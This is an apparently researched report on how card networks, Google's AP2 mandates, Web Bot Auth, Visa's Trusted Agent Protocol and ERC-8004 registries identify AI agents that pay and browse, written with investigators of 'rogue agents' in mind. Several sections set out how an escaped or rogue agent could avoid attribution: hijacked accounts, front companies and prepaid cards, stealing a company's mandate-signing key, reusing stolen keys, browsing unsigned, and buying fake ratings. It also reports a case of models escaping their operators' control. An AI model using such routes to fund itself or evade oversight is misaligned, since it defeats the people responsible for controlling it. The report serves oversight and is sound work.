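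There is no comparable public evidence of a Visa flag. Visa's developer pages do not specify one, and neither SoFi's list nor DECTA's notes on Visa's April 2026 changes include one. Since October 2025, however, Visa has sent banks information about newly approved token requestors when a cardholder sets up a token. A bank that kept this information could recognise later payments with that token as coming from an agent platform. Visa has not made clear whether the information includes the "AI_AGENT" label.

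A token alone does not show that an agent paid, because phones and shops that keep a customer's card on file also use tokens. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* describes how Fiserv, a large payment processor, will request such tokens for merchants. To distinguish agent payments from others, a bank needs either the flag or the identity of the company that requested the token.

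### How a rogue agent could get in

These programmes were built around a verified cardholder and an approved platform, so a rogue agent could appear in their records only by using verification or approval given to someone else. It might take over an enrolled user's account or run on a platform that the network should never have approved.

Taking over an account would be harder where the user approves each purchase, because the passkey is tied to the user's device, and easier where the user has already given the agent a budget and a long time to spend it. Either way, the payment would reach the bank with a valid token and, on Mastercard's network, a flag showing a registered agent. The records would attribute the payment to the cardholder, who would be the victim and not the principal.

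The cardholder's complaint would probably be the first sign of trouble. The bank could then identify the platform, and the platform could look up what instructions the agent had received and from where. This would give an investigator far more to start from than an unfamiliar wallet address. But the bank would first treat the case as an unauthorised payment, and it could refund the customer and close the case without asking whether a thief or a rogue agent had been in control.

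A wrongly approved platform would still need a card to charge. A rogue agent using a front company would have to open a bank account in the company's name, persuade other people to enrol their cards, or find a card that came with weak identity checks. Visa accepts prepaid cards, and people in some countries can buy low-value ones without proving who they are, though the issuing bank's verification at enrolment might still exclude those cards. Enablers are a more plausible weak point, since they manage onboarding for providers that have no Token Requestor ID.

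An approved agent could also become rogue after enrolment, for instance if its operators lost control of it, as happened to OpenAI with the models it was testing in July 2026. Its token would keep working within the user's limits until somebody cancelled the token or the permission expired. The network would have an accurate record of who had been responsible for the agent, but the payment itself would not show that they no longer controlled it.

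### An agent that types in a card number

An agent does not need to join either programme to use a card. It can enter an ordinary card number in a shop's online checkout form, as a person would. The merchant then sends the usual authorisation request, with no agentic token or mention of an agent platform.

The request may even label a purchase made by software as one started by the cardholder. Mastercard's *AN 5524 Cardholder Initiated Transaction and Merchant Initiated Transaction Indicators* (2022) introduced codes for whether the cardholder or the merchant started a payment. A monthly subscription charge would get a merchant-initiated code, while a purchase at the checkout page would normally get a cardholder-initiated one, even if software filled in the form while the cardholder was asleep.

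The agent flag therefore identifies payments made through registered agents, but a payment without it might have come from a person, a script, an unregistered agent working for its owner, or a rogue agent with a stolen card. Estimating agent spending from the flag would leave out all unregistered agents, and treating unflagged payments as human would misclassify those made by rogue agents.

Many unregistered agents will be acting for an ordinary person or business. A developer might give an agent a virtual card number, a substitute that a bank generates for online purchases, without telling the card network what will use it. SoFi's list includes a June 2025 change that lets banks give Mastercard the main account number behind a virtual one, so that fraud monitoring can connect the two. The bank would know whose account the payment came from, even though the payment would not identify the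 agent.

Fraud checks might flag some unregistered agents for other reasons. Mastercard was due to start giving each transaction in several regions a Spend Auth Score in October 2026, rating from 1 to 100 how well the purchase fits the cardholder's usual spending. Visa has a score for detecting enumeration, in which software tries many card numbers to find ones that work. VentureBeat reports that Visa's fraud system examines more than 500 attributes of each transaction. An agent that guessed card numbers or suddenly emptied an account would probably trigger these systems, but monthly payments of $20 to the same hosting company would soon look normal.

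Cards can also connect an agent's wallet to the banking system. SoFi describes new Mastercard identifiers, effective in June 2026, for cards linked to cryptocurrency, and DECTA describes improved indicators for card purchases of cryptocurrency. If a rogue agent spent stablecoins through a crypto card, or used a stolen card to fill a wallet, the bank could see money moving between cryptocurrency and the banking system. It would know the cardholder's name but have no direct sign that software was controlling the transactions.

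### Cards for machine payments

In 2026, both companies extended their programmes to the small purchases that agents make from other software. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June with more than 30 partners, including Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying data from a website a piece at a time.

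Mastercard explains the process using the example of a coffee shop that asks an agent to set up its website. The agent finds suppliers of images, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated cost. The shop approves a spending limit, backed by a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility, and a program on a blockchain records the authorisation. The agent then pays each supplier with vouchers, much as in x402's batch settlement, and the suppliers receive the totals in ordinary currency or stablecoins.

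These purchases of hosting and domain names are among those an agent would make to keep itself running. The suppliers would know what each voucher bought, but Mastercard has not said publicly how much of that detail reaches its own systems or the issuing bank. Mastercard says it credentials every agent, so an unregistered agent should not be able to take part, even if it has enough stablecoins to pay.

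Visa's experiment began earlier and was more limited. The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* (2026) reported that Visa CLI launched on 18 March. The tool lets an agent make card payments by typing text commands, without an API key for each service. The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* described it as a closed beta, with access requested by signing in with GitHub, a website where programmers store code. A GitHub account is poor evidence of identity, since anyone with an email address can open one. The card used for the payments is much better evidence, but neither article makes clear what checks Visa makes when someone links a card, or whether the bank can recognise the payments as an agent's.

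On the same day, Visa (2026) published a card specification and developer software for the Machine Payments Protocol. Sellers using that protocol could therefore accept cards as well as stablecoins, and a card purchase would leave a record with a bank.

### How much agents have spent

The networks have published more about who can use these programmes than about how many purchases agents have made. In September 2025, Fourez and Haymond wrote that Citi and US Bank customers could already use Agent Pay, and that Mastercard expected to include every US cardholder by mid-November. They also announced that Agent Pay would work in ChatGPT's new checkout. These announcements don't show how many people linked a card.

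Mastercard (2026) named 17 banks and payment companies in its Latin American and Caribbean tests. The agents bought cosmetics, groceries, books and digital goods with real debit and credit cards, which shows that agents can pay this way, but Mastercard did not give the total number or value of the purchases. In 2026 Visa was also piloting Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection for businesses that want to serve agents. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* named seven of the partners, including Amazon's cloud division, and reported that Visa expected to make it more widely available that year.

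The only transaction figures cover machine payments and come from research that Visa commissioned with the data company Artemis. The Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions between its launch in mid-March 2026 and 21 April. The average was about 22 cents, although Visa describes it in its summary as a fraction of a cent. Artemis took the figures from blockchain records, so they would not include purchases charged to a card.

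Visa concludes that cards suit consumer-sized purchases, because a fixed card fee would exceed the value of a very small payment. Banks are therefore more likely to see an agent pay for a month of hosting than for a single call to a data service.

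## What Google's Agent Payments Protocol and similar checkout protocols record

A card network can recognise a payment by a registered agent, but the payment message contains little about what the user asked the agent to buy. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to record those instructions. Under AP2, the user gives permission through a mandate, a signed file that the agent presents when it buys something. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the new version lets agents pay while the user is away, for instance to buy tickets the moment they go on sale.

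AP2 is a format for permissions and moves no money. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it "payment-agnostic", so the payment can go by card or in stablecoins over x402. Google, which wrote the protocol, receives a mandate only if it takes part in the sale, for example because the user shops through its Gemini app.

### Roles and mandates

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds and buys the goods. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant payment processor handles the payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, and it must run on ordinary code without a language model. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

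A Checkout Mandate is permission to buy particular goods, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate is permission to pay for them. The credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved verify the Payment Mandate.

Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If they will be away, they approve open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs closed ones that fit the limits. The merchant and the payment processor respond with signed receipts that record success or an error.

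The 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol had an intent mandate for advance instructions, a cart mandate for a chosen basket, and a payment mandate for the card network and bank. In version 0.2, the open Checkout Mandate replaces the intent mandate and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the cart mandate. The Payment Mandate now also has an open form.

### Buying shoes while the user is away

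Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $150 while the user sleeps. The agent drafts two open mandates. The first, described in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, lists the acceptable shoes, the quantity and the allowed shops. The second, described in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, sets a maximum of 14999 cents and lists the shops the agent may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's sample shoe purchase gives the agent an hour. The user reads the mandates on the trusted surface and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has them signed.

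During the night the agent finds an acceptable pair for $139. Under the process in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the shop then sends the agent a signed checkout with the product, price and terms of sale. The agent calculates a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anybody altered the text, adds it to both closed mandates and signs them with its own key.

The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the amount and the payee and issues a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the shoes are on the user's list and that the basket hasn't changed, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks the Payment Mandates again before it does so.

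| Document | Signed by | Contents | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user's key or the agent company's key | Acceptable shoes, allowed shops, the agent's public key | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user's key or the agent company's key | The $149.99 limit, allowed payees, the agent's public key | Credential provider, processor, perhaps the card network |
| Checkout | Shop | Product, price, delivery and return terms | Agent |
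| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | The shop's checkout and its hash | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | Shop, $139, the card used, the hash of the checkout | Credential provider, processor, perhaps the card network |
| Payment Receipt | Processor | Success or error, payment number | Agent, credential provider, perhaps the card network |
| Checkout Receipt | Shop | Success or error, order number | Agent |

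### What each party can and cannot see

The credential provider learns which shop the agent paid and how much, but not that the agent bought a pair of shoes, because the Payment Mandate identifies the checkout only by its hash. The shop does not need to know that the user would have paid up to $149.99. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* presents this separation as a way to give each party only the data it needs.

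In practice the merchant may receive more, because the payment token it handles can contain the Payment Mandate. In AP2's guide to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of a purchase from the catalogue to the order, the agent's platform sends both mandates to the merchant.

The shop also sees only part of the user's permission. If the user had allowed four shops and six models of shoe, the agent would reveal one shop and one model and leave the other entries as hashes. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes to hide the number of entries. To learn how much freedom the user had given the agent, an investigator would need the full mandate, which the agent keeps.

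The agent's side holds the fullest record, with all four mandates and both receipts. An investigator can request these records from the company running the agent, but a rogue agent has no company to ask, so the investigator would have to start with the shop or the credential provider.

A shop that rejects a mandate must return a signed error, such as "invalid_credential" for a mandate that fails verification. An agent that tried forged mandates at twenty shops would leave a record of the refusal at each one, but AP2 has no central place where anyone could notice the pattern.

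The specification does not cover how long anyone must keep mandates or how an investigator could obtain them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells companies that want to use mandates in disputes to store them in their exact original form, because otherwise the hashes would not match. The specification suggests that an automated way to request a Checkout Mandate, using the hash in the Payment Mandate, would be very useful, but it doesn't define one. For now, somebody who finds a suspicious payment at a credential provider has to ask the shop for the Checkout Mandate, which the shop may not have kept.

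### What a mandate proves

An investigator who obtained both halves could use the matching hashes to prove that the $139 paid for this pair of shoes and nothing else. The signatures would show that the holder of one key approved the limits and that the holder of the agent's key made the purchase within them, but identifying those holders would be harder.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign the user's approval. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the key attached to it. The documentation's example is a payment card credential that reveals the last four digits, the card network and an identifier, but not a name. An investigator could reasonably ask the issuer for the name.

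In the other arrangement, the company that provides the agent shows the mandate to the user and then signs it with its own key. The user signs nothing, although AP2's FAQ describes mandates as "user-signed". The mandate is the company's assurance that the user agreed, and it is only as reliable as the company's controls. Shops and credential providers have to decide which companies to trust.

An agent that obtained its company's signing key could therefore approve its own purchases, and the mandates would pass every check. AP2 requires companies to keep the key out of the agent's reach, but a mandate doesn't show whether a company has done so. As on the card networks, an agent with no company behind it would need a real person's credential or a company already trusted by shops and credential providers.

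A genuine signature from a user's device does not show that the user freely approved the purchase, because a thief might have the phone or a fraudster might have talked the user into it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an analysis of the 2025 version, lists mandate spoofing and agent coercion among the protocol's weaknesses. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking an agent with planted instructions, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage. A hijacked agent that stays within those limits produces the same records as one that follows the user's instructions.

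The mandates also contain little about the agent. If the agent's company signed, the company's name may appear, but neither mandate has a field for the model or where it runs. An optional field in the Payment Mandate holds "risk signals" from the trusted surface, which AP2 doesn't define. Shops that want to deal only with known agents must arrange this through the surrounding commerce protocol.

The agent's public key is the closest thing to an identifier. A credential provider could use it to group purchases if the agent kept the same key, but the specification doesn't require this. A valid mandate to buy shoes is also no evidence about the agent's other activity, which may involve other keys, a stablecoin wallet or no payments at all.

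### Standing permissions

A Payment Mandate can let an agent pay repeatedly, either on demand or at intervals from a day to a year, with a limit on the number of payments and a total budget. AP2's examples include twelve monthly payments and a budget of $1,000. A developer could use such a mandate to let an agent pay for its own hosting. If the developer later lost control of the agent, the mandate, like a card token, would keep working until it expired or the money ran out.

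Standing permissions could also produce the system's most useful record, a history of one agent's spending linked to a payment account. To enforce a budget, someone has to add up everything the agent has spent under the mandate. The credential provider is an obvious candidate to keep that history because it checks each payment against the limits.

If a shop cannot tell whether a basket meets the user's conditions, it returns the error "unresolved_constraint", and the agent can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. A bank or credential provider can also demand an extra identity check, like those already used for online card purchases. An agent whose user had disappeared would fail either check unless it controlled the user's device, but a routine hosting bill might never trigger one.

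An agent can also shop without a mandate. AP2 has an error code for sellers that do not accept mandates, and the agent can then use an ordinary checkout. On UCP, the parties use mandates only if the seller and the agent's platform both support them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* tells sellers to declare their support in a file on their websites, so a researcher could count the sellers that accept mandates, but not the mandates they have received. Sellers may have received few so far, since AP2's FAQ places purchases fully delegated to agents "in the near future".

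### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after Google announced AP2. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a guide to AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and to a single payment route, Stripe's SharedPaymentToken.

If the user in the earlier example had bought the shoes this way through ChatGPT, OpenAI would have records of the conversation and the order, and Stripe would have records of the payment details, the shop and the amount. Stripe would have similar records for purchases at other shops that used its tokens. Under AP2, the same purchases might involve a different payment processor each time and more than one credential provider.

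An investigator would therefore have fewer companies to approach, and Stripe could look for patterns across shops without asking anyone else for data. Stripe also helped to develop the Machine Payments Protocol, so it may be able to compare an agent's shopping with its purchases from other software, if something links the two. However, an agent that shops through ChatGPT is using somebody's account on OpenAI's systems, so Stripe's records would help most with a hijacked account or an approved agent that had gone out of control. They would help much less with an agent that ran its own model and paid from its own wallet.

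PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes it as unlikely that any one protocol will dominate, so investigators will probably find records in several formats.

### The FIDO Alliance takes over AP2

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance when it released version 0.2 of the protocol. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop specifications for agent purchases based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. A new group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents. One of the alliance's aims is to give services a way to check that an agent acts for an authenticated user, "distinguishing legitimate agents from unauthorized actors".

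The alliance writes standards and certifies products, so the transfer gives it influence over what mandates contain but no access to the mandates. AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 in August 2026, and that version lacks rules on storage and retrieval. The alliance could help investigators considerably by adding them. The following month Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry had yet to resolve who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

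Banks may eventually also see more of the user's instructions. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today. A bank could then notice that an agent was paying for servers when its user had asked for shoes.

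## How agents identify themselves to websites and registries

An agent may visit hundreds of web pages before it pays for anything, and many visits never lead to a payment. Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their IP address and their user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the weaknesses of both. Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string, and an agent that controls an ordinary browser may keep that browser's string so that pages display properly. Cloud companies rent out their IP addresses, so an address often identifies the cloud company rather than its customer.

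Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose Web Bot Auth, a standard for automated visitors to sign their web requests with a key that the website can look up. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published its first draft on 1 September 2026. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 and may change before then. Developers have already written software for it, including a Chrome extension and a module for the Apache web server. Some agents still send signatures in an earlier format.

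### How an agent signs a request

Suppose a company runs a research agent and owns the domain agent.example. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on the domain. Websites fetch the file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that it came from agent.example.

When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request under RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing web messages. The signature must cover at least the website's name or the page's full address. The software then adds three headers to the request.

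| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The URL that leads to the agent's public key |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the signature covers, its start and expiry times, a fingerprint of the key, and the label "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The website fetches the directory, unless it has a stored copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It then checks the signature and the times. Meunier and Major advise websites to distinguish verified, invalid and unverified results. A result is unverified if the website could not complete the check, perhaps because the directory was offline. If a request has no signature, the website can refuse it and ask the visitor to sign.

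The draft recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours. Until it expires, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can send it to the same website again. If the signature covers only the website's name, they can also attach it to a request for a different page. A nonce, like the one in an x402 payment, would prevent this reuse if the website kept track of the nonces it had seen, but Web Bot Auth makes the nonce optional. A valid signature in a server log therefore shows that somebody with the key recently signed a message for that website, but somebody else may have sent the request.

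The agent's identifier is the URL, not the key, so the company can replace its keys without losing the agent's history. The signature doesn't depend on the IP address, so an investigator could use it to follow an agent from one cloud host to another, as long as the agent kept signing with the same URL. But an agent could lose its history by setting up a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest visitors that want websites to recognise them.

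Stolen keys are a more serious problem, since the draft has no procedure for revoking them. The company can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each website keeps accepting the key until the website's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. A rogue agent with the key could pass as the company's agent until then, or indefinitely if the company never noticed the theft.

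Faulty checking software could also attribute a visit to the wrong company. If a website stores keys without recording which URL each one came from, an attacker can get the website to store a key from the attacker's own domain, then use it to sign a request that names another company's URL. The website will find a matching key and attribute the visit to that company. The company cannot detect this because the website never contacts the company's directory. An investigator should therefore ask how a website checked a signed visit before relying on its record.

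### What Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds

Under Web Bot Auth, any domain owner can publish a key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) uses the same kind of signature but accepts only keys from a directory Visa runs for agents whose companies have passed its vetting. Mastercard also built Agent Pay on Web Bot Auth and will keep its own directory, according to Lohe and Allen's Cloudflare post *Securing agentic commerce*. American Express plans to build on Web Bot Auth too.

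TAP replaces the general "web-bot-auth" label with "agent-browser-auth" for an agent that is looking at products or "agent-payer-auth" for one that is paying. It also requires the nonce. When Cloudflare checks a request on a merchant's behalf, it confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key, and checks the time limits, nonce and label. It then reconstructs the text the agent should have signed and verifies the signature against it.

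The browsing label lets a merchant using TAP see that a Visa-approved agent looked at forty products and left without buying. The card system could not provide this record, because a bank sees an agent only when the agent tries to pay.

The agent can also send information about its user. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* describes data showing whether the consumer has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before, along with optional payment details. The merchant could use this information to link the agent's visit to an existing customer.

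Visa has been working with Coinbase to make TAP compatible with x402. If an agent signed its x402 requests under TAP, the seller could link the paying wallet to an approved agent and, through Visa, to a company. This would make payments by participating agents considerably easier to attribute, but not payments by other agents.

### What websites, delivery networks and directories learn

Many websites leave the checking to a content delivery network, a group of servers that receives each request before the website does. Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services both run one. The network can block the visitor or pass the request on with the result of its check.

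| Party | From a signed visit | From an unsigned visit |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The signing URL, the page requested, the IP address and, under TAP, any data about the consumer | The page requested, the IP address and an unverified user-agent string |
| Content delivery network | The same details, across all the websites it serves | The same details, across all the websites it serves |
| Directory operator | Which website or network fetched the key, and when | Nothing |

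Visa, as the directory operator, learns least about an agent's movements. A website or network that has stored a key doesn't need to fetch it again at every visit, so Visa would see only an occasional request from Cloudflare and could not tell which shops the agent had visited. But Visa does know which company registered the key. An investigator would need Cloudflare's records to find out where the agent went, and Visa's to find out whose agent it was.

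A delivery network can also compare signed and unsigned traffic across the websites it serves. Suppose an agent signs its requests at a large shop and then visits a small forum from the same machine without signing. Neither website's operator would know about the other visit, but a network serving both could match the IP address and the times. Web Bot Auth has no channel for one website to warn another about an agent, so the operator of a shared delivery network is the most likely to notice a pattern across websites, though it can't see traffic to websites that use a competitor.

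Agents sometimes browse through a remote browser, which another company runs on its own servers. The draft allows both the agent and the browser company to sign the request. The browser company's signature shows that it forwarded a request containing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so. If the agent does not sign, a website may still learn which company supplied the browser, and that company can look up the customer's account.

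Cloudflare has also planned a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a website's other bot defences. This would keep shops from turning away customers' agents by mistake, but it would also make a registered agent's key much more valuable to steal, because the thief's traffic would avoid checks that might have caught it.

Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned, and that a missing signature gives a website no information about the visitor. Most visitors who send unsigned requests may be people using browsers that don't sign them. A content delivery network could count requests with valid signatures, but to calculate the share of agents that identify themselves, it would first have to find the agents that don't.

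### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some agents that don't identify themselves come from well-known companies. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

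The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser sends every request to Amazon, so Amazon's records would show a customer's browser and account. Amazon could tell from the account whom the agent was shopping for. A Web Bot Auth signature would instead have given Amazon the agent's identifier without the customer's name.

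On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court found Amazon likely to show that Perplexity lacked authorisation, whether or not customers had agreed to the access. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that "whoever" means a person, that the assistant is a tool, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. Their decision depended on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's directly.

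Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. Amazon had also blocked Muse, an agent from Meta. Amazon might win a different result if it can show that Perplexity's servers behaved differently from what the judges believed.

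The August ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray point out that websites can still enforce their terms of service as contracts, and that the court did not decide how the law treats agents that contact a website from a company's servers or act with less direction from a user. A rogue agent would differ even more from the agent in this case, because it would have no user to whom a court could attribute the access.

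The dispute also shows why a legitimate company might keep its agent anonymous. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. As long as websites treat identified agents worse than anonymous ones, many agents run by legitimate companies will look like ordinary browsers. An investigator who treated every unidentified agent as a possible rogue would spend most of their time on agents like Perplexity's.

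### ERC-8004, a registry open to anyone

Visa decides which agents enter its directory. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries in which anyone can list an agent. Each blockchain that uses it can have three registries: an identity registry that lists agents, a reputation registry that collects ratings from clients, and a validation registry meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

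An owner registers an agent by sending a transaction from their wallet to the identity registry, which issues a token with an ID number. The token has a field for a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of any services it offers. Most owners who fill in the field put the whole file there, and others link to it. The registry also records a wallet for the agent's earnings. This is the owner's wallet by default, and naming a different wallet requires a signature from that wallet. An outsider can therefore look up a wallet address and find the agent registered with it, which isn't possible with x402's own records.

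*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use these registries. It draws on every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the registration files and related x402 payments. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
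|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries that never included or linked to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Entries with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

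The three registries had 173,473 entries in total. The percentages in the table imply that roughly 12,000 of them, or 7%, had both a valid file and a declared service. The number of working agents may be lower, because some of the declared services may not have been running.

Many of the other entries came from mass registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half the total there, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. The 98,702 entries with a usable description had only 14,530 distinct texts, and two templates accounted for 85.2% of the described agents on BNB Smart Chain.

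The wallet that registered an agent may not belong to whoever runs it. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for others, created 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Owners can also sell or give away their entries. The blockchain records each transfer, so an investigator can find the current owner's address but would still need to identify the owner.

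The ratings are even less reliable than the entries. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can create another wallet and rate it from that one. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, so few could have paid an agent through x402 before rating it.

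One rating can also change an agent's average as much as the reviewer likes, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a new rating of $v$ will move the average to a target $\tau$ when

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. On Base, submitting a rating typically cost $0.0027. ERC-8004's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to trust and to leave more careful scoring to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating the reviewers existed yet.

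To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped the wallets with a common source. A common source only suggests coordination, because a platform that funded its customers' wallets would produce the same pattern as one person with a thousand wallets. However, the flagged groups often gave the same scores with the same tags to one agent after another, which looks much more like automated rating than like independent customers.

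A rogue agent could register under ERC-8004 as easily as anyone else and buy a good reputation for a few cents. An entry proves only that someone with a wallet created it at a certain time. It would help an investigator mainly if the agent used it to advertise for customers, since the registration file would then have to include a working address for the service.

### Four claims about an agent's identity

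Companies and journalists often call an agent "verified" or "trusted" without explaining what was verified. Either word can refer to at least four separate claims, and the systems differ in which ones they support.

| Claim | Web Bot Auth | TAP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the same key as before | Yes, and the URL stays the same when the key changes | Yes | Shows the same entry, but its owner may have changed |
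| This key belongs to a named company | Shows a domain, which may or may not lead to a company | Yes, if Visa's vetting was sound | No, since anyone can enter any name |
| This agent acts for a verified person | No | Partly, through data about the consumer | No |
| This agent behaves safely | No | No | No |

Recognising the same key is useful even when nobody knows who holds it, because a website could link a month of visits signed with that key and give an investigator the full record. But the key can pass to somebody else during that time, and if it is stolen, the thief's signatures will still be valid.

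An investigator who can link an agent to a company has somebody to contact. With Web Bot Auth, the strength of that link depends on who owns the domain. A domain that a well-known company has used for years is good evidence, while one registered last week with false details is almost useless. TAP gives better evidence because Visa collects a legal name and business details before it lists a key. A company can use one Web Bot Auth key for all the running copies of its agent, in which case the key doesn't show which copy made a visit.

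Showing that an agent acts for a particular person requires evidence from that person or from someone who has checked their identity. Meunier and Major left this out of Web Bot Auth and advise against tying keys to individuals, because websites could use those keys to track them. TAP can connect a visit to a cardholder, whose bank verified them when they enrolled the card. An AP2 mandate signed with the user's own credential is stronger evidence, because it covers what the user agreed to buy.

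None of these systems can show that an agent behaves safely. Visa approves an agent before most of its activity takes place, and its signature stays valid even if it later escapes its company's control. An escaped agent that still had its key would pass every check described in this section, and the websites it visited would record it as a known agent from a known company.

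## Telling AI agents from scripts and circular payments

An agent that pays over x402 doesn't have to sign its web requests or appear in any registry, so outsiders can recognise it only from its payments. They can count x402 payments, which they can't do for the card networks or AP2, so x402 is the best available test of whether this works. Researchers and blockchain-data companies published several counts in 2026. They found that much of the traffic is money circulating among linked wallets, and that an AI agent and a simple script leave the same kind of record.

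### How researchers count x402 payments

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, by Ling and colleagues, is the most detailed of these counts and covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. On Base, it starts from the AuthorizationUsed entry that the USDC contract logs whenever it carries out a signed authorisation. Transfers unrelated to x402 produce the same entry, so counting every entry overstates x402 activity, giving 140.3 million transfers worth $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer by the addresses that submit these authorisations overstates it far more, giving $42.3 billion, because those addresses also move money for other purposes.

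The researchers therefore kept only the transfers that had the log entry and came through a listed facilitator. They combined two lists of facilitators, one from the data company Allium and one from x402scan, a public explorer of x402 activity. The lists matched on 29 of the 30 facilitators on Base. These two filters left 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million.

They treated the address that signed each authorisation as the buyer's and confirmed that the money had left it. They found 491,587 paying wallets and 116,781 receiving wallets. One person or company can control thousands of wallets, so neither figure is a count of customers, sellers or agents.

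### Money that moves in circles

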